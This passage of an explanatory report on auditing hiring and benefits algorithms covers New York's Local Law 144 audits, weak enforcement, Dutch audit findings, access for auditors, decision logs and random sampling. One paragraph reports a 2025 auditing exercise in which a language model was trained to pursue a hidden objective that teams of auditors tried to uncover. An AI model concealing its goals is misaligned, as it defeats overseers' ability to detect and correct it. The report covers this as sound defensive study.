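Gaps in the records also made it hard to follow a tool over time. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from a new model or from different applicants. Some employers had erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

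### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in late 2023 as a jobseeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice for applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software, give its score different weight and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an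 outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low ratio may invite a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

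Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger set of audits. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. An audit that covers two sexes, seven ethnic groups and every combination of sex and ethnic group has 23 ratios. If low ratios were as rare as in the earlier study and scattered at random, about four in ten such audits would contain at least one.

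### The state's review of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

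Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and the publication of results. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out such audits. The gap between the one problem the department found and these 17 is good evidence that it lacked skill, time or sound procedures, since a simpler hiring model would not have made its review more thorough. However, nobody has confirmed that all 17 were real violations, and the department declined to investigate them fully.

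The department also relied on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, the operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

DCWP has told the city council that it is "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". The city's technology office has experts, but DCWP hardly used them. DCWP blamed a lack of resources for its dependence on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, and promised to consult the technology office.

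The department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and predicts more investigations. If the department starts finding many more violations of Local Law 144 while employers keep using the same kinds of software, that will strengthen the case that audit capacity was the main constraint.

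### What public audit offices have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the spending and performance of the Dutch government, published a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021. In 2022 it used the framework to audit nine government algorithms, ranging from simple decision trees to image analysis. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. Some agencies that had outsourced an algorithm had no proper agreement about who was responsible for it.

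In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had assessed the risks of fewer than half of the systems in use, and only about 5% of all the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. Auditors can't examine even a simple system if they don't know it exists.

The Dutch office also wrote a guide to auditing machine learning with its counterparts in Finland, Germany, Norway and Britain. The guide, first published in 2020, covers documentation, data, performance, fairness and security. According to the guide, auditors need a good general understanding of machine learning, and those who test models themselves must be able to read common programming languages and use suitable software. It also warns that agencies may buy models without enough expertise to understand them. Complexity and lack of skill are hard to separate, because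 an auditor needs more training to test a neural network than a points card.

New York's comptroller has found similar gaps in government. A 2025 report concluded that the state had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI. In August 2026 the comptroller criticised New York City for leaving risk assessments voluntary and relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list of algorithms was the longest yet.

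### Matching remedies to obstacles

| Obstacle | Remedy | Does it get harder as models grow? | Who would usually pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear standards | Fixed rules for samples and reports, and a public archive | No | Government |
| Too few skilled staff | Specialists whom several agencies share | Yes, if they examine the model itself | Government |
| Refused access | A legal right to test or inspect the model | Slightly for outputs, a lot for internals | The model's owner and whoever commissions the audit |
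| Missing records | A log of each decision | Slightly, unless a vendor runs a very large model | The organisation that uses the model |
| Unknown errors | Random checks of people the model did not flag | No | The organisation, and the people it checks |

The first remedy in the table is probably the cheapest. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would follow a standard format and include the tool's version number. Such an archive would have spared the researchers much of their search and stopped employers from overwriting old results. New York had no archive of this kind when they wrote, so its effect on enforcement is unknown.

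American insurance regulators already share specialists through their national association, which can review a complex pricing model at their request. New York's experience shows that even when other parts of government have experts, enforcement staff need a procedure for deciding when to consult them.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need both white-box access and the developer's documents. An auditor who can only query a neural network has to guess which inputs might make it fail. With its parameters, she can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, and so find failures in far fewer attempts. She can also retrain a copy to see whether a safeguard has removed a dangerous ability or merely hidden it. She may also learn from the developer's test results which faults to look for.

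Some of these advantages apply to a benefits agency's boosted trees. A short program could search the model's file and list every branch that uses nationality, even if the model uses it only in rare cases that a sample would miss. Working out the combined effect of many such branches would be harder, and the difficulty increases as the model grows.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams of auditors three days to discover what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but with only four teams, the result could partly reflect their skill. It also doesn't show how much the internals helped compared with the training data. Goyal and colleagues studied a much narrower question,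 about gaps between groups, and found that extra queries helped more than deeper access.

Owners object to giving auditors deeper access mainly because a competitor might learn trade secrets, the training data may contain personal information, and a thief who copies a model's parameters can keep using them indefinitely. These are reasons to control access, but they seldom justify refusing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, with legal penalties for leaks. Some of New York's auditors used databases that showed them only the relevant records. An owner can also run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists, and cryptographic proofs can reduce the need to trust the owner's figures.

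An auditor's access should depend on the question she has to answer. To calculate New York's impact ratios, she needs reliable data on applicants but not the vendor's code. Groves and colleagues' findings suggest that a law could get her that data by extending the employer's duties to the vendor. If she has to find out why a model treats a group badly, she has a stronger claim to see inside it. That work costs more for larger models because it takes more computing power and rarer skills.

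### Keeping a record of each decision

Suppose a benefits agency investigates a woman in March, and she complains in November. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs at least five records:

| Record | Entry for March |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with its digital fingerprint |
| Inputs | One earlier overpayment, a 30% swing in income, moved house four months ago, and 297 other facts |
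| Output | A score of 0.62 |
| Threshold | Investigate at 0.60 or above |
| Human action | A caseworker read the file, agreed with the flag and opened an investigation on 14 March |

The auditor loads version 3.2, enters the recorded facts and gets 0.62, which confirms that the log matches the model. The woman then proves that she had not moved house. When the auditor corrects this error and runs the model again, the score is 0.55, which is too low for the model to have flagged her.

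If any of the records were missing, the auditor could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the agency replaced the model in June and lowered the threshold to 0.50 in July. If the new model gives the woman 0.48, an auditor with only that model might think the agency had ignored its own rules. An auditor with the old model but only the new threshold would conclude that a score of 0.55 would have triggered an investigation anyway. The caseworker's entry shows whether anyone had a chance to notice the mistake. If the log also included how long the caseworker had the file open, the auditor could judge how serious that check was.

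This method works as well for 500 boosted trees as for a points card. The 300 numbers used in one decision take up about 2.4 kilobytes, so the inputs for a million decisions would fit on a cheap memory stick. The agency must also keep every version of the model, which is easy for boosted trees. It is harder for a large language model run by a vendor, because the vendor may withdraw the old version and the model may give different answers to the same question. The agency would need to store the full instructions and response, and get the vendor to promise to keep the old version available.

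Logs have other drawbacks. They contain personal data, so the agency must protect them and eventually delete them, but deleting them too early would leave auditors without the records they need. An agency could also alter its own log. It could make such changes detectable by sending a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each day's entries to an outside body.

European banks must keep enough information to rebuild the machine-learning models they use for capital, so detailed records are practical for organisations with money and staff. Rotterdam's auditors could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, so agencies should record why they chose a model and its threshold as well as what the model did. A perfect log would let the auditor confirm the score of 0.62 and test what would have changed it, but it wouldn't explain why a complex model produced that score from those 300 facts.

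### Checking people the model did not flag

An agency seldom discovers overpayments to people it never investigated, and this can make a biased model look fair.

Suppose a model scores 50,000 women and 50,000 men, and investigators check everyone it flags. They find overpayments for 40% of the flagged women and 40% of the flagged men. An auditor who looks only at these cases would conclude that the flags are equally reliable for both sexes. The agency then checks a random sample of 1,000 unflagged women and 1,000 unflagged men, and finds overpayments for 20 of the women and 60 of the men.

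| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 800 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 480 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 48,800 | 49,200 |
| Overpaid in the random sample | 2% | 6% |
| Estimated overpayments missed | 976 | 2,952 |
| Estimated share of overpayments caught | 33% | 10% |

The last row is the number of overpayments caught divided by the estimated total, for example 480/(480 + 976) for women. The model catches about a third of overpayments to women but only a tenth of those to men. It also flags more women than men, although overpayments to men are more than twice as common. An auditor can't see any of this from the flagged cases alone.

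Chance could account for part of the difference, because the samples are limited. The 95% confidence intervals for the random samples imply that the share caught is roughly 26% to 47% for women and 8% to 13% for men. These ranges are far apart, so samples of 1,000 are large enough here. The agency would need to check more people to detect a smaller difference or to study a small group.

A more complex model doesn't require a larger sample. But the checks are expensive, and in this example they would raise the number of investigations from 2,000 to 4,000. They would also burden 1,920 people who had not been overpaid. An agency could reduce the harm by spreading the sample over a year and checking the records it already holds before it asks anyone for bank statements or visits their home. It should also hide from investigators which cases were chosen at random, as Rotterdam did in its 2017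 trial, so that they examine all cases equally carefully.

America's tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, has long audited a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used those audits in a study of racial disparities. They estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select them. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The random audits let the researchers simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit, and they found that a system designed to detect the most unreported tax would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. Some policy choices, such as focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax, tended to increase the disparity. The researchers could not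 have tested these alternatives properly using only returns that the agency already considered suspicious.

A lender can't check whether someone it rejected would have repaid, but it can approve some such applicants at random and see whether they repay. If it lent €2,000 each to 500 of them, and 20% defaulted without repaying anything, it would lose €200,000 before counting the interest from the others. A large bank could find that cost reasonable, since it would otherwise never learn which good customers its model rejects. A small lender might need to share the cost and the results with others.
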